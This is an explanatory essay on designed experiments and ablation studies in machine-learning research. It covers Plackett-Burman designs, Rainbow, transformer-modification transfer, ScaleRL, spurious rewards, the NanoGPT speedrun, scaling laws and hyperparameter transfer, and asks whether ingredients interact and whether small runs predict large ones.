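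During the Second World War, Robin Plackett and Peter Burman devised patterns for testing changes to an anti-aircraft shell fuse in few runs. One pattern tests up to 11 changes in 12 runs. Each change is on in six runs and off in the other six. Within each group of six, each of the other changes is on in three runs and off in three. When researchers compare the two groups' averages, the separate effects of the other changes cancel out.

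Testing ten changes one at a time takes 11 runs, including one of the unchanged system, and the estimate of each change's effect uses only two of them. The 12-run pattern takes one more run but uses all 12 for every estimate, which cuts the variance from random error to a sixth.

The weakness is that each estimate of a separate effect also includes parts of the pairwise interactions. Box and Bisgaard (1992), in *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?*, reanalysed a study of ten possible causes of surface defects on car instrument panels. Three causes clearly stood out, but Box and Bisgaard warned that assuming only separate effects matter can be risky. The pattern offers some protection if few causes are important, because the 12 runs include all eight combinations of settings for any three causes.

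More runs give more protection. For ten changes, the choices include:

| Runs | What the team can estimate |
|---|---|
| 12 | The ten separate effects, if interactions are small |
| 32 | The ten separate effects, clear of pairwise interactions |
| 128 | The ten separate effects and all 45 pairwise interactions, if more complicated interactions are small |
| 1,024 | Every effect and every interaction |

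The 32-run and 128-run patterns come from NIST's *Fractional factorial design specifications and design resolution*. A team can manage with fewer than 32 runs. Box and Hunter (1961) show in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* that repeating the 12-run pattern with every change reversed gives 24 runs, which can measure up to 12 separate effects without mixing them with pairwise interactions.

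They also describe a case in which this kind of reversal prevented a mistake. A new factory took far too long to filter its product, and people at a meeting suggested seven possible explanations. Trying every combination would have taken 128 runs. Engineers began with eight runs, which seemed to show that three changes would each help: using well water, filtering at a higher temperature and adding caustic soda more slowly.

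They then ran the eight opposite combinations. The apparent benefit of temperature almost disappeared, from 16.6 minutes to 0.4. It had most likely come from an interaction between the other two changes. The average filtration times in minutes were:

| | Town water | Well water |
|---|---|---|
| **Caustic soda added fast** | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| **Caustic soda added slowly** | 65.4 | 42.6 |

On its own, well water made filtration slower, and adding the caustic soda slowly barely helped. Engineers who tested the water first and rejected it would probably have stopped at a filtration time of 65 minutes. Other pairs of changes could have explained the results, so the factory ran further trials with only these two changes. Filtration then took about 40 minutes, and the factory adopted both.

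If complicated interactions are small, planned experiments reduce an impossible number of tests to a number that grows roughly in proportion to the number of changes. Each test still costs as much, so 12 runs the size of GPT-4.5's would use up a research compute budget like OpenAI's in 2024. A team with enough chips could do all 12 at once, but a follow-up like the factory's has to wait for the first results.

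### Where neural networks differ

McNerney and colleagues assume that designers guess at random, learn nothing from earlier attempts and never change which parts affect which. They acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* adds that models like this leave out the exchange between science and technology, which can show designers where to look.

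Neural networks depart from the model even further. When researchers replace one layer and retrain the network, the numbers in all the other layers change too. If we applied the model literally, *d* would be about 100 for a 100-layer network, and halving its cost would take 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as many attempts. Language models have improved far too quickly for that to be right.

Training adjusts the affected parts to suit the new layer, so the assumption that they get random new costs fails. For every number in the network, training calculates which direction of change would reduce the error, much as if all the dials on Simon's safe showed at once which way to turn them. This makes a large amount of interdependence harmless.

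But training gives no such hints about most of the choices developers make beforehand, such as the type of layer, the mix of text and the training settings. The design-complexity model may still describe the search among these choices, with *d* as the number of choices that researchers must reconsider when they change one. Researchers would have to measure *d* by experiment, and it could be small even if every number inside the network depends on every other.

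A trained network is also harder to test than the machine in the model, whose cost is the sum of its parts' costs. A network's errors can't be divided among its layers in that way, so researchers can't judge a change by adding up the results for the parts it affects. They usually have to measure the output of the whole network.

Planned experiments suit neural networks better because they need only a score for the complete system. But it is hard to decide what counts as one change. A new layer may work well only with a different learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the network's numbers. In the earlier example, A could be the new layer and B the learning rate that suits it. A researcher who tries such a layer only at the old rate will reject a good idea. Trying five learning rates for each of the 12 combinations in her plan would take 60 runs.

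The size of the network can matter in the same way. Researchers can't detect this if every run uses the same small size, but they can run the plan at two or more small sizes and check whether the effects stay the same. They still have to assume that the trend continues up to the size they care about.

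## Do the ingredients of a modern model help separately or only in combination?

The best-known studies of the ingredients in AI recipes use two simpler kinds of trial. In an add-one trial, researchers add one ingredient to a plain system and measure the gain. In a leave-one-out trial, they remove one ingredient from the complete recipe and measure the loss. If the ingredients don't interact, the gain from adding one should be about equal to the loss from removing it.

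Suppose a fault lowers a system's score by 10 points, and either of two ingredients fixes it. Adding either one to the plain system raises the score by 10 points, but removing either one from the complete system changes nothing, because the other still fixes the fault. The ingredients overlap, so a researcher who tests each one alone will overestimate their combined benefit. If instead each ingredient works only alongside the other, adding either one alone has no effect, and removing either one from the complete system lowers the score by 10 points.

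### Six improvements to a game-playing program

DQN, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. It trains a neural network to predict how many points each possible move will eventually bring, and usually makes the move with the highest prediction. Other researchers published many improvements to it, and Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six of them in one program. They compared programs on 57 games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert's average score:

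| Program | Addition to DQN | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | 79% |
| Double DQN | A correction for predicting too many points | 117% |
| Noisy DQN | Random variation inside the network, so that it tries unusual moves | 118% |
| Prioritised double DQN | The double correction, plus more practice on moves it predicted badly | 140% |
| Dueling double DQN | The double correction, plus separate estimates for the situation and for each move | 151% |
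| Distributional DQN | Predictions of a range of outcomes instead of an average | 164% |
| Rainbow | All five, plus multi-step learning, which counts real points over several moves | 223% |

Rainbow, the combination, beat each improvement used alone, but by less than the separate gains would suggest. Adding the five separate gains to DQN's score gives 298%, while Rainbow reached 223% even with a sixth ingredient. This comparison is rough because medians don't have to add up and some scores come from earlier papers.

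Hessel and colleagues then removed each ingredient in turn. Removing prioritised practice or multi-step learning reduced performance most, and the full program beat both of those reduced versions in 53 of the 57 games. Removing the double correction or the dueling design made little difference to the median score, although each had looked valuable when added to a simpler program.

Hessel and colleagues suggest why the double correction made little difference in Rainbow. Rainbow's distributional ingredient can only predict totals between −10 and +10, and the real totals were often higher, so Rainbow tended to predict too few points. A correction for predicting too many therefore had little to correct. They add that it might matter again if the allowed range were wider.

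The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes Rainbow's success to its ingredients repairing different faults. It also cites a 2021 study by Obando-Ceron and Castro, who argued that smaller benchmarks can reveal different interactions between the same components.

Nobody tried every combination because it would have taken too much computing time. Training on one game took about ten days on one chip, so running Rainbow and its six reduced versions once on every game would take nearly 4,000 chip-days. Running all 64 combinations of the six ingredients would take about 36,000 chip-days, or about a century on one chip.

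### Changes that fail in another codebase

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) investigated why so few published changes to the transformer had caught on. They rebuilt more than 40 of them in one shared training codebase. For each change, they trained a model that had roughly the same size, or needed roughly the same computation, as a standard transformer with 223 million parameters, and they kept the training settings fixed wherever they could. They then fine-tuned each model on three language tasks and separately trained it to translate English into German.

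Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small, made the model bigger or slower, or came from the codebase Narang and colleagues used.

A codebase includes an optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network's numbers), default settings and many small decisions that papers leave out. A change that works in only one codebase may depend on some of these, or its original gains may have come from luck or from a comparison with a badly tuned model. Narang and colleagues favour the first explanation, but they didn't test it by rerunning the changes in their original codebases.

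The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. Of the 12 groups of inventors they contacted, six replied, and all six confirmed that the rebuilt version of their design was correct. The researchers also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat their first attempt, and the best was still worse than the ordinary transformer.

Their results include weak evidence that two of the changes interact. They measured each model by its loss, the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. Replacing the usual method of keeping a network's numbers in range with a simpler one, RMS norm, cut the final loss from 1.838 to 1.821. In models that also used a starting scheme called Rezero, the same replacement raised the loss from 1.858 to 1.875. But each final loss comes from a single run, and averages over five shorter runs show almost no difference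 between the two Rezero models, so the reversal may be due to chance.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer ideas. They trained 19 altered versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model and scored them on 12 benchmarks. To measure the effect of chance, they trained the unaltered model three times from different random starts, and its average score typically varied by 0.2 percentage points. After they allowed for the number of versions tested, only two versions showed improvements too large to put down to chance, and the larger improvement was 0.9 points. One of these two versions failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

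They also tested a few changes in pairs, which makes their study one of the nearest things to a direct measurement of interactions in current language models. QK-Norm rescales the numbers that an attention layer compares, and Selective Attention reduces the weight of distracting words. The table gives their gains over the unaltered model, in percentage points:

| | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
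|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Selective Attention | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Sum of the two | 0.98 | 2.46 |
| Both changes in one model | 0.23 | 1.18 |

At both sizes, the two changes together did slightly worse than QK-Norm alone. Each estimate of an interaction combines four scores, so it is noisier than any single score. The shortfall at the smaller size is about twice what chance would typically produce. At the larger size it would be about three times, if scores there vary as much as at the smaller size, which Zhao and colleagues didn't check. The effects of the two changes probably overlap, which is plausible because both alter the same calculation.

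Their other informative pair combines QK-Norm with GeGLU, which changes a different kind of layer. At 1.2 billion parameters, the separate gains add up to 0.58 points and the pair gained 0.34, a difference that chance could easily explain. At 3 billion, this pair had the highest score, 0.3 points above QK-Norm alone. The gains might add up, or the changes might even help each other, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test GeGLU alone at that size.

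### Taking a reinforcement-learning recipe apart

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran both add-one and leave-one-out trials on a recipe for reinforcement learning. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. The study used more than 400,000 chip-hours.

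They wanted to distinguish choices that make a model learn faster from choices that let it end up better. To do this they fitted a curve to each run:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

*R*(*C*) is the pass rate after *C* chip-hours, and *R*₀ is the starting pass rate. *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited training. *C*ₘ is the number of chip-hours needed for half the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

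A choice can slow learning and still raise the ceiling. Letting the model write longer answers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but also increased *C*ₘ from about 2,500 chip-hours to 11,300. The fitted curves imply that after 4,000 chip-hours, a run with longer answers has made only 12% of its eventual gain, compared with 70% for the standard run. A team that compared the two runs at that point would pick the standard run, despite its lower ceiling. Larger batches, which use more attempts for each update, also slowed learning and raised the ceiling.

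The researchers began with trials that each added one choice to the plain recipe. Each trial took 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours, about two days on 80 chips. They couldn't run the plain recipe for much longer because its training became unstable. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and switched one choice at a time to its original setting or an alternative. These leave-one-out runs took 16,000 chip-hours each, about eight days on 80 chips. Testing all combinations of just eight choices at that length would have taken 4.1 million chip-hours, ten times the budget of the whole study.

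The two kinds of trial gave very different results:

| Choice | Added to the plain recipe | Removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | No clear change in ceiling |
| CISPO, a different training formula | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower learning |
| Ignoring problems where every attempt gets the same score | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower learning |
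| Updating the model continuously while it generates answers | Much faster learning | Similar ceiling, slower learning |

In the leave-one-out trials every ceiling was within 0.02 of the others, which is also the margin of error that Khatri and colleagues estimated from three identical runs of ScaleRL. The separate choices mainly affected how fast the model learned. (The effect of continuous updating is less certain, because an appendix credits it with raising the ceiling too.)

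The precision fix shows how such an overlap can arise. One group of chips generates the model's answers and another updates the model, and their software calculates slightly different probabilities for the same word. The original training formula is very sensitive to these differences, so more precise arithmetic helps it a lot. CISPO is less sensitive to them, so a recipe that already includes it gains much less from the more precise arithmetic.

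But dropping the precision fix would be a mistake, because when Khatri and colleagues removed it from a run on a much larger model, that model did worse. Leave-one-out trials can make each of two overlapping ingredients look useless even if removing both would badly damage the model.

CISPO also makes other choices less important. The original formula limits how much each attempt can change the model, and the setting of that limit changes the ceiling. With CISPO, several quite different settings of the corresponding limit worked about equally well. A developer can therefore test fewer combinations by choosing ingredients that tolerate changes elsewhere.

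The choices improved stability more together than the separate trials suggested. The plain recipe became unstable after about 3,500 chip-hours. Adjusting the limit extended this to about 5,000, the precision fix to 6,000 and CISPO to 7,000. If these extensions added up, using all three would give about 11,000. ScaleRL was still stable at 16,000 and, with a larger batch, at 100,000. It also includes other changes, so the extra stability can't all be attributed to these three. But none of the three was enough on its own for long training, and ScaleRL remained stable when any one choice was reversed.

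These are whole-system tests, but they use little compute compared with pre-training. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5's final run is about 214 million chip-hours on an older chip, more than 13,000 times as many as one leave-one-out run.

### When a random reward works

The starting model is an ingredient of reinforcement learning too. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that it can matter more than whether the reward has anything to do with the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

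| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards decided by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. When the researchers repeated the experiment on eight more models, other Qwen models also gained from most of the false rewards, but models from Meta's Llama family and the Allen Institute's OLMo family gained little or got worse.

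Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a limit in the training algorithm on how far one update can change the model. They show that this limit tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most often, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math worked through problems by writing Python code, which it could not run, in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code.

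The switch to code can't explain the whole gain, however. With those accuracies, the model would start at

0.65 × 60.9% + 0.35 × 28.0% = 49.4%

and could reach 60.9% at most, by using code every time. That is a gain of 11.5 points, just over half of the 21.4 that random rewards produced. The rest must come from getting better at one or both kinds of answer.

Memorised test problems may be part of the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also attributes the difference between the families to test problems in Qwen's training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that help the model recall memorised answers. Shao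 and colleagues found that rewards other than the correct one changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on a 2025 mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended.

Other work suggests that the effect isn't limited to Qwen and doesn't depend on memory alone. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), false rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, which it almost never used code to solve. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled.

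Researchers can see that the stages of training interact without settling the cause. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives cleaner evidence of this because it trained two starting models on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards. One model changed more than the other, and only the starting model could account for the difference.

This casts doubt on findings tested on only one starting model. Many papers on reinforcement learning had used only Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods, one that rewards the model's most common answer and one that trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others. A reported gain of 20 points on Qwen2.5-Math may come from a better method, or the training may only have strengthened something the model already did. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several families of models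 and including a random reward for comparison.

Following that advice takes more runs. Testing five rewards on ten models takes 50 runs, compared with five runs on a single model. A company that cares only about its own model can avoid most of these runs, but it may have to repeat some tests whenever it changes its pre-training. The repeated tests can use little compute compared with the pre-training. Khatri and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as the model's pre-training.

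### Do separate improvements stack?

Some people who doubt that AI research can speed up dramatically have a more practical worry, that tricks used in a training run may conflict because each depends on details of the surrounding software. For example, one trick might need to read numbers that another saves time by never storing. The team must then give up one of them or find a clever way to reconcile them, and a large training run contains a great many tricks. If tricks usually conflict like this, running ten times as many small experiments would mostly produce improvements that nobody can use together.

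The best public evidence against this comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. If every record had contributed equally, each would have made training about 4.6% faster than the one before.

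When the record training time in the NanoGPT speedrun reached three minutes, the code already combined a new optimiser (Muon), QK-Norm, extra connections between layers, less precise arithmetic in the last layer and many other changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how contributors then cut the time by another 20%.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that nearly all these gains came from reaching the target with less calculation. They would be less impressive if contributors had mainly written faster kernels, which can hardly conflict with a new training method.

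A series of records is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Contributors kept a change only if it improved the current code, so every change on the list had to work with the ones before it. METR points out that the list leaves out failed attempts. It also doesn't show what would happen if two teams improved the code separately for a year and then merged their work.

Where the changes came from partly answers this objection. METR sorted the records by whether contributors had imported the technique from papers or software libraries, adapted it or invented it. Imported techniques made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3 times and invented ones 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total of 31. So the largest share of the speedup came from techniques that other people had developed for other systems.

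Other projects have also adopted improvements from the speedrun. Muon, which came from the speedrun, is part of the training recipes for two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The programmer Andrej Karpathy added many of the speedrun's improvements to nanochat, a separate codebase. He reports beating GPT-2's original benchmark score for about $73, compared with about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Better chips account for part of that saving, but the improvements evidently didn't depend on the speedrun's own code.

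ScaleRL is a similar case. Khatri and colleagues took all of its main ingredients from earlier work by several companies and research groups, and the combination worked better than any of the published recipes they compared it with. This is consistent with the finding that most changes to the transformer fail in a new codebase, because the minority of ideas that do work for a new team often work well together.

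The sceptics are right that someone has to fit the ingredients together, and a large company's training software is far more complicated than the speedrun's. They are also right that ten times as many ideas wouldn't bring ten times the progress, though the experiments suggest a different reason, which is that when ideas overlap, each new one leaves less for the others to fix.

### How common each case is

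Improvements add up most reliably when they leave the model's calculations unchanged, as faster kernels do, or when they fix unrelated faults. Other improvements often seem to overlap. At least two of Rainbow's six ingredients mattered much less in the full program than they had on their own. In ScaleRL, several choices raised the performance ceiling when added to the plain recipe, but none clearly changed it when removed from the full recipe. Zhao and colleagues tested both changes separately for two pairs of transformer changes. The changes in one pair probably overlap, and those in the other show no clear interaction.

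An ingredient's benefit also often depends on the starting model, the training settings or the codebase. Nobody has a good estimate of how often, because when an idea fails in a new system, the failure looks the same whether the idea needed something from its original system or never worked at all.

None of these studies found an ingredient that was clearly worthless alone but valuable in combination, the case that would slow research most. They were unlikely to find one, because each of Rainbow's ingredients had already proved useful without the other five, and Khatri and colleagues built ScaleRL from the changes that did best when added one at a time. Two changes that help only together would have failed those earlier tests and been left out.

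Researchers could look for such pairs among the ideas they have rejected. Twenty rejected changes make 190 pairs. One run of Zhao and colleagues' smaller models takes 16 hours on eight chips, so testing every pair once at that size would take about 24,000 chip-hours, or roughly $50,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Repeating each run to reduce the effect of chance, or adjusting the settings for each pair, would multiply the cost several times, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of a laboratory's research budget.

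## Can a small complete system stand in for a full-size one?

Searching for pairs of changes that work together costs about $50,000 only because the models used are small. A developer who finds such a pair in a model with 1.2 billion parameters still has to find out whether it will help a far larger one.

Much of the dispute about whole-system tests is over whether small-scale runs predict what happens at full size. If they do, researchers still need to test whole systems, but they can use small ones, which take less compute.

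Small runs are useful if they let a researcher predict which design will be better at full size and roughly by how much, even if a change helps the small model less than the large one.

### Scaling laws

The main tool for this is the scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of several small runs and then extend to larger ones. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a simple version:

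*L*(*C*) = *A* / *C*ᵅ + *E*

*L* is the model's loss after training with compute *C*. *E* is a floor that no amount of training can get below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* and α (alpha) are fitted constants, and α sets how fast the loss falls towards the floor.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide numbers for an example. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, took the floor to be 1.9 and found an α of about 0.093. A transformer trained with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations had a loss of about 5.3, which is 3.4 above the floor. According to the formula, every thousandfold increase in compute divides the part above the floor by 1,000^0.093, or about 1.9:

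| Training compute (operations) | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 10²¹ | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the models in the study were far too small to use that much compute. Such predictions can be accurate. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

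Predictions from small systems can also be wrong. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a scaling law under which developers with more compute should use most of it on a larger network and relatively little on more text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the network and the text should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly. Researchers later traced the 2020 mistake to the small size of OpenAI's test models, the omission of some parameters from the count, and a warm-up period that was the same length in every run. The two laws roughly agree at the sizes OpenAI had tested and diverge beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who followed the 2020 law at the scale of 2023 would have needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same result, although they don't know how many developers did.

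### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

A small run is a fair guide to a large one only if both models have suitable training settings, and the best settings change with model size. The most important setting is the learning rate. In one test in *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022), the best learning rate changed about tenfold as the network's layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units wide. The small network's best rate gave very bad results in the large one.

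This happens because each unit in a layer adds up signals from every unit in the layer before. The connections start out random, so many of the signals cancel. But a training step adjusts all the connections in a coordinated way, and the effects of those adjustments add up. With the usual kind of optimiser, each connection moves by about the learning rate, so

effect of one step ≈ learning rate × width

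A step that suits a width of 128 is therefore 32 times too large at a width of 4,096. Yang and colleagues developed a set of rules called μP to correct for this. In most layers the learning rate falls in proportion to the width, so 0.008 at a width of 128 becomes 0.00025 at 4,096. Other rules adjust the first and last layers and the random starting numbers. A researcher can then tune a small model and rescale its settings for a large one.

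Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed OpenAI's published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the pre-training.

The theory covers only width, and more recent work has tested what happens when other things change:

- Depth: in *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings from a small image model transferred to wider networks but not to a much deeper one.
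- Length of training: *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that longer runs need a lower learning rate, and corrects for this with a cube-root rule. A run eight times as long would use half the rate.
- Data: according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the small model has to train on the same dataset as the large one. It also can't be too narrow, though a width of about 500 is often enough.

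Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, combined rules for adjusting settings when width, depth, training length and the number of examples per step change. They gave 13 kinds of component in a 50-million-parameter model their own settings, then transferred them to a run with about 600 times the compute. Compared with using the same settings everywhere, separate settings made training 2.3 times faster in the small model and, without further tuning, 1.32 times faster in the large one.

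Researchers can also fit a formula to the best learning rates of several small models and extrapolate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, using models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained one 12-billion-parameter model with the predicted rate and another with settings transferred by an extended version of μP. The model with the predicted rate did consistently better. For a run on eight times as much text, their formula multiplies the rate by 0.48, almost the same correction as the cube-root rule gives. Both methods rely on small runs, so the result shows which way of extrapolating worked better and doesn't suggest that developers need to tune at full size.

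### How often small models pick the better data

DataDecide is the most direct public test of whether small training runs lead to the right decisions. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, using about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the dataset that gave better results in smaller models also produced the better billion-parameter model, judged by ten question-answering benchmarks.

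Using models with 150 million parameters gave the correct pick in about 80% of the 300 pairs, or roughly 240, while random guessing would average 150. The study increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the size. Each small run therefore used about a 44th of the compute of a large one.

Many of the 60 or so mistakes probably involved datasets of nearly equal quality, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Scores varied even between identical billion-parameter runs, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some datasets.

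Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results at several sizes and extrapolating, but none gave more accurate decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size. A fitted curve can in principle reveal that one dataset will overtake another, but the small differences between datasets were hard to separate from noise.

A better way of scoring the small models helped more. Benchmark scores normally reflect only whether the model's top answer is right. Magnusson and colleagues also measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can improve long before that answer comes first. With this measure, decisions on five benchmarks were more than 80% accurate and took only 0.01% of the large model's compute.

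But these results cover only choices among datasets, and the "large" model had a billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The 80% success rate may not hold for frontier models.

### An advantage that shrinks with size

Results for optimisers look less encouraging. The standard optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each number in the network separately. Newer optimisers such as Muon treat the numbers in a layer as a table and adjust them together. Their inventors often reported that these optimisers made training 1.4 to 2 times faster.

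In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned eleven optimisers and compared them on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that part of the advantage reported for other optimisers over AdamW came from comparisons in which AdamW was badly tuned. In one widely copied recipe, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast.

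The best optimisers' advantage over AdamW shrank as the models grew. They were up to 1.4 times as fast at 130 million parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that the optimiser Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. A laboratory that had tested Muon only on its smallest models would have overestimated its benefit for larger ones.

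Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute this. They found that Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the settings changed correctly with model size. The advantage quickly disappeared when the settings stayed fixed.

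One of those settings, weight decay, may explain the disagreement. It pulls the network's weights slightly towards zero at every training step. Qiu and colleagues found that weight decay should fall as the network gets wider, and that this correction matters a great deal for Muon. Wen and colleagues had concluded from their smaller models that the learning rate was the only Muon setting they needed to change with size. They checked their predicted settings against a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW.

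Small errors in settings matter because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If the scaling exponent α is 0.05, as some estimates for language models suggest, a loss that is 2% too high wastes about 40% of the compute (0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4). That is enough to hide the benefit of an optimiser that is 1.4 times as fast.

Qiu and colleagues' result is consistent with the use of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. But neither study tested models larger than 1.4 billion parameters. When an advantage shrinks as models get larger, researchers may not know whether the idea itself has stopped working or its settings just need to change. They can investigate with more small runs, as Qiu and colleagues did, but they need more than one run at each size.

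### Do the biggest advances appear only at large scale?

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, argues that the most important advances don't show up in small runs. He divides advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every size, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until the model is large. He estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total efficiency gain, mostly because of the transformer and designs derived from it. If laboratories can find such advances only with large runs, a software intelligence explosion is less likely.

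The post draws on experiments by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, who added several published changes to small versions of GPT-2. They measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the original model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the changed model needs. A gain of 2 means that the change halves the cost, and a gain below 1 means that it makes training less efficient:

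| Change | Classed as | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The two changes above plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

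Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. Rotary position embedding gives the model each word's position relative to the others, and FlashAttention does the standard attention calculation faster. Josephson contrasts layer normalisation, which already helped the much smaller networks of 2016, with multi-query attention, which developers adopted widely only when models became large.

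These experiments only weakly support his argument. They cover only two small model sizes, and neither of the compute-dependent changes improved on the original model. The clearest pattern is that the supposedly compute-independent changes lost much of their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size.

Sanderson and colleagues also used the wrong measure for multi-query attention. It was designed to make a trained model cheaper to run, and the training loss they measured doesn't capture that saving. As a model writes, it stores information about every earlier word, and each of its attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) normally keeps a separate store. In multi-query attention the heads share one store, so a model with 16 heads needs a sixteenth of the memory for this information.

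Researchers could already measure the saving on small models. In the original 2019 paper, which Sanderson and colleagues cite, multi-query attention cut the time to generate each piece of text from 46 microseconds to 3.8, about 12 times faster, with almost no change in translation quality. Few developers may have cared about generation time in 2019, but they could have used simple arithmetic to predict the saving in a large model. They would have needed training runs only to check that sharing the store didn't make the model much worse.

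Josephson's other main example, the transformer, also came from small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the training runs in the original 2017 paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 could do that in about 11 hours at its theoretical top speed.

Barnett examined 36 innovations used in the pre-training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or on no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training, often because they did the same calculation faster. These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed the ideas at scale. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute behind a typical innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year.

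### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues provide much better evidence that some advances depend on scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above the floor.

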